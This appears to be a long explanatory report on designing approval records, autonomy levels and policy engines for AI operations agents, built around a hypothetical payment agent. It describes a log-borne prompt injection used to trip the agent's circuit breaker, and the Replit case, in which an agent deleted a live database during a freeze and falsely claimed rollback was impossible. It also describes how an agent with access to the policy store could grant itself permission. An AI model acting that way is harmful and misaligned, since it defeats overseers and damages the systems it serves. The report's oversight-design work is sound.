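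A fixed cutoff does not solve this. Jarmak cites a practitioner who suggests roughly 95% unmodified approvals as a starting point for promotion, but notes that no measurement supports that figure. An agent could reach 95% with 19 unmodified approvals out of 20, but the confidence interval would then run from about 76% to 99%. Its lower end reaches 95% only after 73 unmodified approvals in a row.

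A record without failures also has limits. If restarts failed 1% of the time, the probability of 300 clean restarts in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 clean runs, the organisation can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives this upper limit approximately. If the payment agent restarts 20 programs a day, a 1% failure rate means a failed restart every five days on average. The organisation would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

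Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do. One failed restart every five days may be tolerable for a stateless program with several spare copies, but the same failure rate would not be for changes to a firewall rule that could expose customer data. Jarmak recommends first deciding how large an increase in failures would make the higher level unacceptable, then calculating how many observations are needed to detect it.

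These calculations also assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. Three hundred restarts on quiet nights are weak evidence of how restarts will go during the busiest sale of the year. A new model version also weakens the record, because the record comes from a somewhat different agent than the one that will use the higher level. Jarmak and *The Security Autonomy Matrix* both treat a change of model as a reason to reconsider the agent's level.

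### Why restarts reveal nothing about credential rotation

Jarmak uses credential rotation, which means replacing a password or key with a new one, to show why a good record in one class of action should not count towards another. A restart affects a running program, and another restart can often repair the damage. Even hundreds of clean restarts do not test the steps of a rotation, which changes settings in many places, cuts off any program that still uses the old key, and may lock out the engineers who would have to fix it.

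The agent would struggle to build a separate record for key rotations. If the payment service rotates ten keys every quarter, 300 rotations will take seven and a half years, and the organisation will surely have changed the model by then. Jarmak concludes that for some actions, a local record cannot justify more autonomy, even if every observed outcome is clean. Irreversible actions with a wide impact should always need human approval. Jarmak's own agents may restart services freely but need fresh confirmation each time they delete a code branch.

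Practising in staging would produce results faster, but only some of them would carry over to production. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) points out that trading with simulated money can show that an agent respects its limits, but not how it copes when a real market has too few buyers. Similarly, a staging copy of the payment service may lack the forgotten monthly billing program that still uses the old key. Good results in staging might justify letting the agent rotate one unimportant production key while an engineer watches, but they would not justify letting it rotate the key to the bank connection unsupervised.

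### Lowering a level

A level should fall when the evidence for it gets worse or becomes old. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* gives every grant of autonomy an expiry date. If the responsible person does not renew the grant in time, actions the agent used to perform alone need approval again. The guide also recommends measuring how long a decision to lower a level takes to reach the software, because the agent keeps its previous level of autonomy until then.

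Podala Narasimha's design includes a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands the incident to a person. It trips after repeated failed repairs of the same program, repeated policy rejections, or a change that does not improve the problem that prompted it. If the payment agent keeps restarting a program that is slow because of a faulty database, the breaker stops it after a few attempts.

A level may also stop being justified even if the agent has not changed. Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. The payment agent's 300 clean restarts are still valid evidence during a record-breaking sale, but they may not apply to such heavy traffic. In Shajari's framework, the system recalculates the agent's authority when relevant conditions change, but never raises it above a ceiling that a responsible person or organisation has set.

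Queued actions also need attention when the level falls, because the system may have already authorised them. Shajari gives the agent's authority a version number that increases whenever the authority changes. Each action carries the number that was current when the system authorised it, and an enforcement point rejects actions with an old number.

Shajari tested these ideas on trading software connected to a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved from familiar to unfamiliar conditions while the agent stayed the same. The agent lost its permission to place live orders of up to $10,000 and could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000. It regained its authority when familiar conditions returned. In another test, the software rejected an order that it had authorised before the reduction, before the order reached the broker. These scripted tests show that the logic works as designed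 in one program, but not that reducing authority prevents losses. None of them raised an agent's authority gradually from a low starting point.

Weber and Taneja require a person to restore an agent's level after a demotion, while Shajari's test restored it automatically. Automatic restoration is reasonable if unusual traffic caused the demotion, because the agent's record is intact and applies again once traffic returns to normal. If the agent's own mistakes caused the demotion, its record is worse, and a person should decide whether it can be trusted again. In both cases, a waiting period would help keep an agent near a threshold from switching back and forth between levels.

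The payment service's levels in production might look like this, with invented values:

| Action | Starting level | Highest level it can earn | What lowers the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read payment logs | Acts alone | Acts alone | Queries for unrelated customer data |
| Restart a stateless program | Acts after approval | Acts after notifying staff | A program still unhealthy after two restarts |
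| Raise a shop's rate limit | Acts after approval | Acts alone up to a cap | An increase that helps a fraudster |
| Add a firewall rule | Proposes only | Acts after approval | A rule that blocks legitimate traffic |
| Rotate a credential | Proposes only | Acts after approval | A rotation that cuts off a working program |
| Delete a storage volume | No authority | No authority | Not applicable |

### Demotion as a way to attack the agent

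Automatic demotion gives an attacker a way to disable the agent. Suppose the payment agent restarts failed programs at night without approval. An attacker could plant instructions in the logs for actions that the gateway is certain to reject. If the agent follows them often enough, the repeated rejections open the circuit breaker, and the next failed program stays down until an engineer wakes up.

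Shajari's framework limits this kind of attack. Before a warning from a monitoring tool can reduce the agent's authority, the system checks whether the evidence is valid and applies to the current situation, then uses a policy to determine the response. Irrelevant changes have no effect. In one test, a new colour theme on a dashboard did not change the agent's authority. The system can also restrict only the affected actions instead of shutting the agent down, and the agent can regain its authority once the evidence supports it again.

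None of this stops an attacker who causes real failures, for example by flooding a program with traffic so that every restart fails. The demotion is then probably correct, because the restarts are not helping. The organisation can still reduce the harm from the delay by alerting the on-call engineer immediately after each demotion and letting the agent keep reading logs, so that a diagnosis is ready when she arrives. It should also investigate sudden demotions as possible attacks, especially when the events behind them all trace back to text that an outsider could have written.

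## Approvals given by a named person

Several of the payment agent's autonomy levels let it act only after approval. These levels offer protection only if the organisation can show who approved each change and the agent cannot use that approval for anything else.

### Who counts as a named approver

Attribution is the recorded link from a change to the person or policy that approved it. When a person approves a change, the link must lead to a named approver, an identified individual whose decision allowed that specific change. Many systems keep records that don't meet this requirement.

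A login proves only that someone entered a system. If an engineer signs in at nine and the agent edits a firewall rule through her session at eleven, the log shows her name next to a change she never saw. Schrock (2026) points out in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* that access control usually authorises sessions rather than individual actions. It therefore misses fraud inside a valid session. For example, a criminal might pose as a supplier by email and get an employee to change the supplier's bank details.

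A shared account is worse, because six engineers who use the same password look identical in the log. Microsoft warns that agents that share a secret are also hard to tell apart, and that a misbehaving one is slow to cut off.

An approval record needs both the approver's name and her job title. A title such as "head of security" shows what authority she had, but not who she was, because the post may have changed hands since or a deputy may have been covering that day.

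An "approved" log entry could come from a careful decision, a default setting or a program. Schrock adds that such entries usually sit in a database that the operator of the approval tool can edit, so an outside auditor has to trust the operator.

Agents make this harder because they may act under their own identity, with a user's permissions, or with a mixture of the two. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool ran but not who authorised it. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named owner, and logging the role the agent used and any user it acted for. But the owner is responsible for the agent in general and may never have seen the specific change, so the owner's name can't replace the approver's.

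### What the record needs

Suppose the payment agent proposes to block a range of addresses that fraudsters are using. A complete approval record might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Block 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 on the payment firewall | The agent uses the approval for a different rule |
| Approver | Ines Moreau, head of security | Nobody can ask the approver for her reasons |
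| Initiator | Payment agent, on a task from Tom Adeyemi | Someone approves their own request unnoticed |
| Policy version | Firewall policy, version 7 | Auditors apply rules that did not exist at the time |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 09:12 | Someone adds the approval after the change |
| Expiry | 6 October 2026, 09:27 | The agent uses the approval weeks later |
| Outcome | Rule active at 09:14, other traffic normal | The record shows a permission but not what happened |

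The outcome, like the track record behind a promotion, has to come from the live system rather than from the agent. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture on adding approvals to software, describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent then claimed a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, and no human had seen the exact database command before it ran.

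### A receipt for a $2.4 million transfer

Schrock's paper describes in detail how software could produce such a record. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, develops the system described in the draft, and Schrock's entry in the IETF's document register shows no sign that the IETF has adopted it. Version 12 replaced version 11 within weeks in August 2026 and expires in February 2027, so details may change.

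In the draft's example, an agent asks to release a wire transfer of $2.4 million. The software first writes the request as an action object, a structured record of one operation. The record contains the action type, the treasury system, the transfer number, the amount and currency, the beneficiary's account, the agent's identity and the applicable policy, version 12 of a rule for wires over $100,000. The account number can appear in scrambled form, as long as the system that sends the money can recompute it.

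The software then calculates a fingerprint of the action object. Two programs might list the same fields in a different order, so it first rewrites the object in a canonical form, in which the same content always produces the same text. It then applies SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number:

action hash = SHA-256(canonical form of the action object)

If the agent changes the amount by one cent, the hash changes completely, and in practice nobody can construct a second transfer with the same hash.

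Next, the software prepares a record for each approver to sign, called an authorisation context. It contains the action hash, a hash of the exact policy text, the initiator, the approver, the system that will check the approval, and the times of issue and expiry. It also contains a nonce, a random number used only once, so that nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one. In the example, the software issues the context at 17:21:05 and it expires fifteen minutes later, at 17:36:05.

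The policy requires two approvers, and each gets a separate context with the same action hash but a different nonce. Both contexts also share a second random number that identifies the approval attempt. Without that number, someone could combine one approver's signature from an abandoned attempt with the other's from a later attempt and present the two as a joint decision.

One of the two approvers is the financial controller, named Jordan Chen in the draft. Chen's device displays the transfer and requires a fingerprint or PIN, then signs a hash of the context with a key that never leaves the device. The company that runs the approval service does not have the key, so it cannot forge Chen's signature. If Chen refuses, the device signs the refusal and the attempt ends. The agent gets no authority unless both approvers approve.

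Before the money moves, the system that sends it recomputes the hashes and checks the signatures, the time window and its own current policy. It also checks that the approvers are the people the policy selected, because valid signatures from two people the agent chose would be worthless. The check can succeed, fail or remain undetermined. It is undetermined if, for example, the list of revoked keys is unavailable, and that result does not count as approval. In Schrock's design, even a successful check is only evidence, and a separate authorisation server, which issues permissions, decides whether the transfer may go ahead.

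Finally, the system marks the authorisation as used, in a single step that only one request can complete, and rejects it if the agent presents it again. This works only among systems that share a record of used authorisations. Two payment systems with separate records could each accept the same authorisation once. The finished receipt contains the action object, the signatures, the record of use and proof that the receipt is in a tamper-evident log. An auditor can check the receipt years later without contacting the approval service.

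How much protection an approval gives depends on where it is checked. Protection is strongest when the system that sends the money checks it. A gateway between the agent and that system also stops a mistaken or manipulated agent, but someone who controls the gateway's code can bypass it. Protection is weakest when the software produces receipts without blocking anything.

### Why the initiator may not approve

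An approval is useful because it adds a second decision. If a prompt injection made an agent request a transfer and the agent could approve its own requests, it would approve that one too. When the approver's key is on a separate device, the injected text can't produce the approver's signature, though it can still change what the agent proposes.

The agent can still mislead the approver through the explanation it attaches to a request. Schrock lets the agent give a reason for asking, such as that the amount exceeds its limit, and add up to 280 characters of explanation. An attacker who controls the agent also controls that explanation. The approver's screen therefore has to show it as plain text, label it as the agent's unverified claim and keep it apart from the details of the transfer. The policy software must not drop an approver or relax a limit because of anything the agent writes there.

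Requiring two approvers also guards against one dishonest or careless employee, but it doesn't stop two employees who collude, or one who has registered under two names. Schrock acknowledges that a receipt only makes such fraud easier to trace.

### What a receipt does not prove

A receipt proves that a particular key signed a particular action, but not who was holding the device. A directory links each key to a name, and the receipt is only as reliable as that directory. If the company that runs the approval service also controls the directory, it can register its own key under Jordan Chen's name and sign any action as Chen. Schrock therefore wants the organisation to control the directory, or at least to countersign each new entry. Even then, Chen could have given a colleague the device and the PIN.

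A receipt also does not prove that the approver understood the request. Schrock considers the most serious risk to be a screen that shows one transfer while the device signs another. The draft requires the approval software to build the display from the same data it hashed. For the largest transfers, the software must also show the amount and beneficiary on a second screen that the approval service does not control. These measures make deception harder, but an approver can still read an accurate screen and miss that the beneficiary is wrong.

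The receipt shows that the system used up the authorisation, but it doesn't prove that the transfer happened. The bank may still have rejected the payment afterwards, so the outcome needs its own field, filled from the bank's confirmation.

A receipt remains valid as evidence after someone revokes the approver's key, which is correct if the approval was genuine. But anyone who steals the key can sign a new approval and backdate it. An auditor who has only the receipt's own timestamps can't tell a backdated approval from a genuine one, so the organisation needs an independent record of when each approval arrived, such as a log that outsiders also keep copies of.

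The evidence for the design is mathematical models and software tests. The models show that, under their assumptions, no authorisation can be used twice and no initiator can approve its own action. They do not cover the directory or the log. The check before execution has 27 test cases, all from the same project as the code. That code does not yet implement three of the draft's requirements, including the lower rating for a directory that the approval service controls. In July 2026, an outside programmer's verification program passed 164 tests from an earlier test set. None of this work measured whether real approvers catch bad transfers.

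### When the action changes after approval

Suppose Moreau approves the block on 256 addresses, and the agent then finds more fraudulent traffic and widens the block to 65,536. With a hash, the firewall's gateway rejects the wider rule because its hash is different, and the agent has to ask again. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes that programmers review before merging, can work the same way. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, new changes to a pull request cancel an earlier approval by Copilot, the platform's AI assistant, just as they cancel a human's, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

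A change in the live system that leaves the action the same is harder to catch. Suppose an engineer approves the deletion of a storage volume that no program is using, and ten minutes later a colleague connects the billing program to it. The command, its hash and the signature are still valid, but the deletion would now destroy live data.

UT Austin's lecture deals with this by including preconditions in what the human approves. In its example, the human approves an agent's publishing a make-up quiz on the condition that the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it. The software checks both facts again immediately before it acts. If either has changed, it stops, reports what it found and prepares a new proposal for the human. Schrock's minimal action object has no field for preconditions, although an organisation could include them among the action's parameters. For the storage volume,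 the precondition would be that no program is connected to it.

Under strict binding, even trivial changes need a new approval. An approver who sees the same request three times in an hour may stop reading it. One remedy is to approve an exact limit instead of an exact value. Moreau could allow the agent to block any addresses within a named range of 1,024 for the next fifteen minutes, if the gateway can enforce that limit. She would then be responsible for every block within the range, including those she did not foresee.

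### When one click covers forty steps

An agent that repairs slow payments may present a forty-step plan with a single approval button. Whether all forty steps are attributed to the person who clicks it depends on what the button was attached to.

If the plan lists forty exact commands and the software hashes the list, the approver has approved each command, and the record can show this. If the plan reads "fix the slow payments", she has approved a goal, and the agent will choose the commands later. UT Austin's lecture rejects approval of goals because the targets, values and means of rollback emerge only while the agent works. Schrock defines an action as a single operation and requires a new approval if a plan grows beyond what the approver signed.

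An approval that lists the exact steps still has two weaknesses. First, later steps often depend on earlier results. If step 12 of 40 fails, the remaining steps will run on a system in a state that nobody reviewed, so the approval should lapse at the first unexpected result. Second, the software has to mark each step as used, or the agent could run step 12 repeatedly under the same approval.

Reading a list of forty steps at twenty seconds a step takes more than thirteen minutes, nearly all of a fifteen-minute window. An approver who clicks after twenty seconds has had half a second per step. Her name would be on the record as approver of all forty steps, but she could hardly have considered them.

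Separate autonomy levels reduce the problem. If 34 of the steps read logs and five restart stateless programs, and the agent has earned the right to do both without approval, the approver only has to review a firewall change. She can see that change in full, with its exact addresses and preconditions. Schrock likewise intends signed approvals only for rare, high-risk actions, and would handle large volumes of actions with limits and lists of what is permitted.

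### When the person who instructed the agent approves its work

Tom Adeyemi asks the payment agent to deal with the fraud, and the agent proposes the firewall rule. If Adeyemi also approves the rule, the request and the approval come from the same person.

Schrock's ban on self-approval does not by itself stop an employee from approving a transfer that she told the agent to prepare. The software compares the approvers with the initiator, and in the wire-transfer example the initiator is the agent. To exclude the employee, the organisation has to write the policy so that she isn't an eligible approver, and it can do that only if the record also identifies who instructed the agent.

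When a programmer gives GitHub Copilot's coding agent a task, the agent submits the result as a pull request. If the project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns users that their own approval of a Copilot pull request does not count towards the required number, and that another reviewer has to approve it. An earlier version of the page explained that this applies to the person who asked Copilot for the change. The rule does not protect projects that require no approvals.

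Since September 2026, administrators can let Copilot give approvals that count towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Such an approval has no named approver and is in effect a decision under a policy that the administrators set. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The announcement of the approval feature does not specify whether Copilot's approval counts on Copilot's own work. If it does, a project that requires one approval would accept Copilot's approval of a change Copilot wrote, even though approval from the person who asked for the change would not count. Administrators should test this before turning the feature on.

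Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally make that certification. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility.

Under the kernel's rule, the person who instructed the AI must sign for its work. This is compatible with GitHub's rule because the kernel's sign-off establishes who is responsible for the patch, while a separate maintainer decides whether to accept it. GitHub's required approval is supposed to be that kind of independent check, so the requester can't provide it.

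In October 2026 the kernel's maintainers also agreed to drop the "Assisted-by" line, which contributors were supposed to add when an AI tool had helped. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only about 10% of recent patches carried the line, although the real share of AI-assisted patches was surely much higher. Dropping it may be reasonable for code that others will review before anyone runs it. But changes to a live system need a record of the agent's part, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an AI or a person initiated a change, or check whether the requester and the approver were the same.

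Adeyemi asked for an end to the fraud but did not specify this rule, so his approval does add a human judgement to the agent's. He may also know the problem best. But he wants the task finished, and if he misunderstood the problem when he gave the instruction, he will probably misunderstand the proposal in the same way. The organisation should require someone else to approve a firewall rule that could expose customer data. If a stateless program needs a restart when Adeyemi is the only engineer awake, his own approval is better than an hour of failed payments, as long as the policy allows it and the record shows that he both gave the instruction and approved the restart.

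### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires something close to a named approval for only one use of AI, identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, generally forbids the user to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. There are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

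For other high-risk systems, the duties are more general. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An organisation could meet the oversight duty by appointing a supervisor for the whole system, without recording who approved each action. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

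The payment agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure, whereas restarting payment programs and editing firewall rules are ordinary IT work. An organisation that records a named approver for each of the agent's firewall changes would therefore go further than the Act requires.

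## Approvals given by a written policy

An action has a policy approval if a written rule allowed it in advance and the record identifies that rule, even if nobody sees the request before it runs. For example, at 03:10 the program that passes payments to the bank stops responding, and the payment agent restarts it. The log entry might read "allowed by the restart policy, version 4, owner Priya Nair".

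Pre-approved standard changes rest on the same principle, but an agent's steps are not fixed in advance, so software has to check each request against the rule before it runs. If the record shows a restart but no rule that allowed it, nobody approved the restart, even if it was harmless.

Financial regulators already accept a decision-maker that is not a person, as long as the record identifies it. In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which took effect in January 2018, sets out what investment firms have to report about their trades. When a firm decides on a trade itself, for its own account or for a client who has left the choice to the firm, Article 8 requires the report to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the decision. Article 9 requires the same for decisions about how to execute the trade, such as which trading venue to use. The firm gives each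 algorithm its own code, uses that code consistently and never reassigns it.

A regulator can use that code to find every trade that a faulty algorithm made, but not to find out who was responsible for the algorithm, because the field holds either a person's identifier or an algorithm's. The parallel with agents is also imperfect, because a trading algorithm chooses the trade, as the payment agent chooses the restart, while a policy only determines whether that choice may go ahead. An agent's record therefore needs to identify the agent, the policy and the policy's owner.

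### What makes a policy a valid approver

Suppose an auditor asks in December why the agent was free to restart that program in October. She can find out only if the policy had all of these at the time:

- **An identifier**, so that the record points to one rule and not to "company policy" in general.
- **An exact version**, because someone may have edited the rule since October. A hash of the text, like those in signed receipts, proves which wording was in force.
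- **An owner**, a named person who can explain the rule and can change or withdraw it.
- **A scope**, meaning the agent, operations and targets that the rule covers, such as restarts of six listed stateless programs.
- **Limits** within that scope, such as three restarts an hour.
- **An expiry date**, after which the rule allows nothing until the owner renews it.
- **A reproducible decision**. Anyone who repeats the check with the same request, policy version and circumstances should get the same result.

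The record has to include the circumstances too. Whether a restart is within the hourly limit depends on how many came before it, so an auditor who has only the request and the policy can't repeat the check.

### Mandato's signed mandates

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes a policy format with most of these properties. The name comes from the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, under which one party acts on behalf of another. In the proposal, a mandate is a digitally signed document with eight parts:

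M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ)

Here id is the identifier, P is the principal who gives the authority, and A is the agent, including its model version. Σ is a list of grants, Γ holds conditions such as the time of day, and V is the validity period. D determines whether the agent may pass its authority on to other agents, and σ is the principal's signature over everything else.

Each grant covers one tool or family of tools. It constrains the tool's arguments, sets an oversight class ("auto", "confirm" or "forbid") and can set a quota. The constraints are simple, such as an exact value, a list or a numerical range, so that someone can explain each check in one line.

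A proxy, which is a gateway like the one in Podala Narasimha's design, applies a decision function, δ, to every tool call c:

- δ(c) = PERMIT if an admissible grant is marked auto;
- δ(c) = ESCALATE if an admissible grant is marked confirm;
- δ(c) = DENY otherwise.

A grant is admissible if the signatures are valid, the call falls within the validity period and meets the conditions, the tool matches, the arguments satisfy every constraint, and the quota is not used up. The decision does not use a language model.

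Suppose Nair signs a mandate with two grants (the values here are invented). The agent may restart any of six stateless programs without confirmation, up to three times an hour. It may also raise a shop's rate limit to at most 2,000 requests a minute, but only with confirmation.

| Request | What the proxy finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the program that passes payments to the bank | Program on the list, second restart this hour, grant marked auto | Permit |
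| Raise a shop's limit from 300 to 900 requests a minute | Below 2,000, grant marked confirm | Escalate |
| Delete a storage volume of old logs | No grant for deletions | Deny |

The proxy holds the rate-limit call and shows a person the request and the clause that triggered the escalation. It logs the mandate version, the decision and the result of each check for all three requests.

A fourth restart within the hour has no admissible grant because the agent has used up its quota, so the proxy denies it without asking anyone. If Nair wants the agent to ask a person at that point, she has to add another restart grant, marked confirm and without the quota.

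Overlapping grants are more dangerous. Read literally, the function permits a call if any auto grant matches it, even if another grant marks the same call confirm or forbid. Suppose the mandate forbids restarts of the program that stores card numbers, and a later version adds an auto grant for restarting any program. The proxy would then permit the forbidden restart.

Mandato also includes ratification, in which the principal retroactively approves an action that the proxy had denied or escalated. The principal signs a new record, and the log keeps the original decision. Civil law similarly lets a principal adopt an act that exceeded an agent's powers. Suppose the proxy denies the fourth restart, an engineer restarts the program by hand, and Nair ratifies the restart in the morning. She has accepted responsibility for the restart but not approved it in the sense used here, because an approval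 comes before execution. If she ratifies such restarts every week, she should widen the policy or find out why the program keeps failing.

Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi reports a plan for testing it but no results. Racioppi acknowledges that the claim that signing a mandate is a legal act of delegation is also untested.

### When the approver does not answer

In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose a broader system that also has three outcomes: Allow, Deny and Approve. "Approve" is a confusing name, because it means a person still has to approve the action. In one example, a bank's fraud agent may place a temporary hold on a high-risk transaction by itself, but needs a fraud officer's approval before it blocks an account.

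The agent continues if the officer agrees, and the action ends if she refuses. If she doesn't answer in time, the software either ends the action or keeps holding it, depending on the organisation's settings, and neither setting counts silence as consent. Mandato's proxy also holds an escalated call, but its decision function has no outcome for an approver who never replies.

Ending the action is usually the better setting for the payment service. If the agent asks at 03:10 to raise a shop's limit for a sale and the manager agrees at 09:00, the sale may be over and the higher limit may help only a thief. A held request would need a fresh check of the circumstances before it ran. Ending the action does little harm, since the agent can ask again. If the matter is urgent, somebody should also alert a second approver.

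UPA handles overlapping rules more cautiously than Mandato. The software collects every rule that matches a request, and Deny overrides Approve, which overrides Allow. It also denies any request that matches no rule. However, the paper is inconsistent about rules with different priorities. In one passage, the software compares priorities first, so a high-priority Allow would override a lower-priority Deny. In another, Deny always takes precedence. An organisation that adopts the design has to decide which order applies before it relies on a Deny rule.

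Each UPA rule has a permanent identifier, such as "ProductionDelete", which audit records can cite. Someone could edit the rule and keep its identifier, so the identifier alone doesn't show which wording was in force. The version field in a UPA policy document doesn't show this either, because it gives the version of the policy language. UPA treats ownership as accompanying documentation, so the software applies a rule with no owner as it applies any other.

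Raghav and colleagues tested a prototype themselves. It gave the expected decision in all nine basic cases, and with 1,000 rules the median decision took about three milliseconds. On their own benchmark of 1,400 business scenarios, it was right 94.1% of the time, with about 83 wrong decisions. The overall rate doesn't separate wrongly permitted actions from wrongly blocked ones. For a live system, that difference matters most, because wrongly permitting a deletion is far more serious than wrongly blocking a restart.

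### A policy that approves everything

A policy can have an identifier, a version, an owner and an expiry date and still allow the agent to use any tool on any target. Every change the agent made would then have a policy approval, but the policy would not block any of them.

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for software that checks agents' actions, allows a request by default if no rule matches it. The software also allows requests when no policy is loaded, and it treats an empty list of permitted tools as permission to use every tool. It must deny an action, however, if the check itself fails. An organisation can change the default for unmatched requests to deny. If it doesn't, the payment agent could delete a volume because nobody wrote a rule about volumes. That deletion would have no policy approval, because no rule permitted it.

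An owner can check whether a proposed policy is too broad by running it against past requests and some dangerous ones it should refuse, such as deleting last week's transactions. UPA includes a replay mode for this. If the policy refuses none of the dangerous requests, it is too broad to count as a decision about any of them.

### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Suppose a policy lets the agent raise a shop's rate limit by up to 20% at a time. Five 20% increases in one afternoon would multiply the limit by about 2.5 (1.2⁵), although each complies with the policy. Setting a maximum value for the limit prevents this. Mandato's quotas can also cap a running total, such as the sum of all payments made while the mandate is valid.

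Misuse that combines different tools is harder to prevent. The agent may be allowed to email shops and to read customer records so it can diagnose failed payments. If it emails one shop's customer list to another shop, each call can still satisfy its own grant. Racioppi says Mandato cannot prevent such misuse.

A proposed extension to UPA records earlier behaviour and uses that record in later decisions. One sample rule requires human approval when more than five agents or people have written to the same storage area within a day and others have read what they wrote, because the agents may be using the area as an unofficial message board. Raghav and colleagues have not tested the extension. It also depends on someone anticipating the combination, and it covers only actions that pass through the gateway. The safest course at the payment service is to withhold one of the two permissions, or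 to require confirmation for any email the agent sends after reading customer records.

### A language model as the judge

Some rules are hard to express as lists and ranges. For example, "Raise the limit only if the shop's explanation is plausible" requires judgement. Whoever writes the policy may want to leave that judgement to a language model, and GitHub now lets administrators allow Copilot to approve code.

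When a language model judges requests, the same request may get different answers, because models usually choose their words partly at random and an updated model may judge differently from its predecessor. UPA allows a model to score requests for signs of attack, and a sample rule denies any request that scores at least 0.80. If a request scores 0.81 on one run and 0.79 on the next, the agent can get it through by trying again. An attacker can also write an explanation designed to persuade the model.

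Raghav and colleagues claim that the same request and rules always produce the same decision, but this holds only if the model's score is also the same. Storing each score lets an auditor repeat the arithmetic, but not the judgement that produced the score. Mandato avoids the problem by keeping language models out of the decision.

A model can also affect the decision earlier, by translating a request from ordinary language into a form that the rules can process. UPA's prototype uses a model for this and correctly translated the one example in the published test. If the model mistook "clear out the old volume" for a request to read the volume, the rules would permit the wrong action even if the rules were correct. An agent that calls tools with structured arguments doesn't need this step, because the gateway can read the arguments directly.

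A sensible compromise is to let a language model make a decision stricter but never looser. For example, it could escalate a change that the written rule permits if the shop's explanation looks suspicious. The model's inconsistency would then cause some unnecessary questions, but it wouldn't let through a change that the rule would have stopped.

### A policy whose owner has left

Suppose Nair leaves the company in November and her mandate is valid until March. Restarts made before she left still have a sound approval, because the record shows who owned the policy then. The mandate's signature remains valid after she leaves, so the proxy keeps permitting restarts until the mandate expires or someone revokes it. Until then, nobody is responsible for noticing if the rule becomes unsafe.

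The organisation should name a successor, who reads the policy and signs a new version. Until then, the restarts should need confirmation from the on-call engineer. Denying them outright could leave a crashed program down all night.

Mandato also accepts a role or a whole organisation as the principal, so a mandate can remain in force when staff change. However, a role, like a job title in an approval record, does not identify a person, so the organisation also needs a record of who held the role on each date.

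### Changing a policy is itself an approval

If someone changes the rate-limit grant from confirm to auto, the agent can make any increase up to 2,000 requests a minute without asking a person first. Whoever makes that change approves all of these increases in advance, including some that a manager would have refused.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, distinguish the authority to apply current rules, the authority to approve a particular request and the authority to change the rules. They offer a method for working out who can really cause an action. An analyst lists every route by which the action could happen, including routes that begin with a change to the rules. For each route, she identifies the trust domains it needs. A trust domain is a part of the organisation or system under common control, so three approvers whose accounts one administrator can take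 over count as one domain. A group X can cause action a if it contains all the domains that at least one route needs:

EA(X, a) holds if there is a feasible route w to a with Req(w) ⊆ X

In the paper's example, a device signs documents. Normally, one domain sends the command and another accepts it and signs. But a third domain can install maintenance software and then produce the signature by itself. The smallest groups that can cause a signature are therefore the first two domains together or the third alone, so one party is enough even though the control appears to require two.

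The payment service could have the same weakness. Raising a shop's limit to 900 normally requires a request from the agent and a manager's confirmation. If Tom Adeyemi can edit the policy alone, he can change the grant to auto, tell the agent to raise the limit, and change the grant back. The log will record a permitted call under a valid policy version, and the edits Adeyemi made to allow it will appear only in the policy's history.

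A change that widens a policy should therefore have a named approver who did not write it and who has the authority to approve the actions it will allow. The record should include the old text, the new text and the approver's name. As Raghav and colleagues recommend, the agent should have no access to the policy store; otherwise it could give itself permission.

Small technical settings can undo these protections. In Microsoft's draft, each folder can have its own policy file, and a file in a lower folder cannot override a ban set higher up. But the lower file can switch off inheritance, which excludes all the policies above it. Read literally, the draft lets anyone who can edit the lower file remove the ban.

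The method gives a wrong answer if the analyst misses a route, such as one through a forgotten maintenance account. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its three authors work for a security company, Havenlon. Their analysis of the company's own protocol still shows the value of looking beyond the ordinary route. That route needs five trust domains, but replacing a certificate opens another route that needs only three.

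### The person behind the policy

One policy can derive its authority from another. Mandato, for instance, lets an agent pass part of its authority to a second agent if the new mandate is no broader than the original, lasts no longer, and never changes an action from confirm to auto. The chain of authority must still lead back to a person. If policies could authorise each other in a circle, an agent would have permission to act without anyone having decided that the risk was acceptable.

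Proposed record formats do not always require this link. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, drafts a standard record of checks made before an agent acts. Its fields include the action, the estimated risk, the level of assurance required and whether the check succeeded, but a reference to an accountable human is optional.

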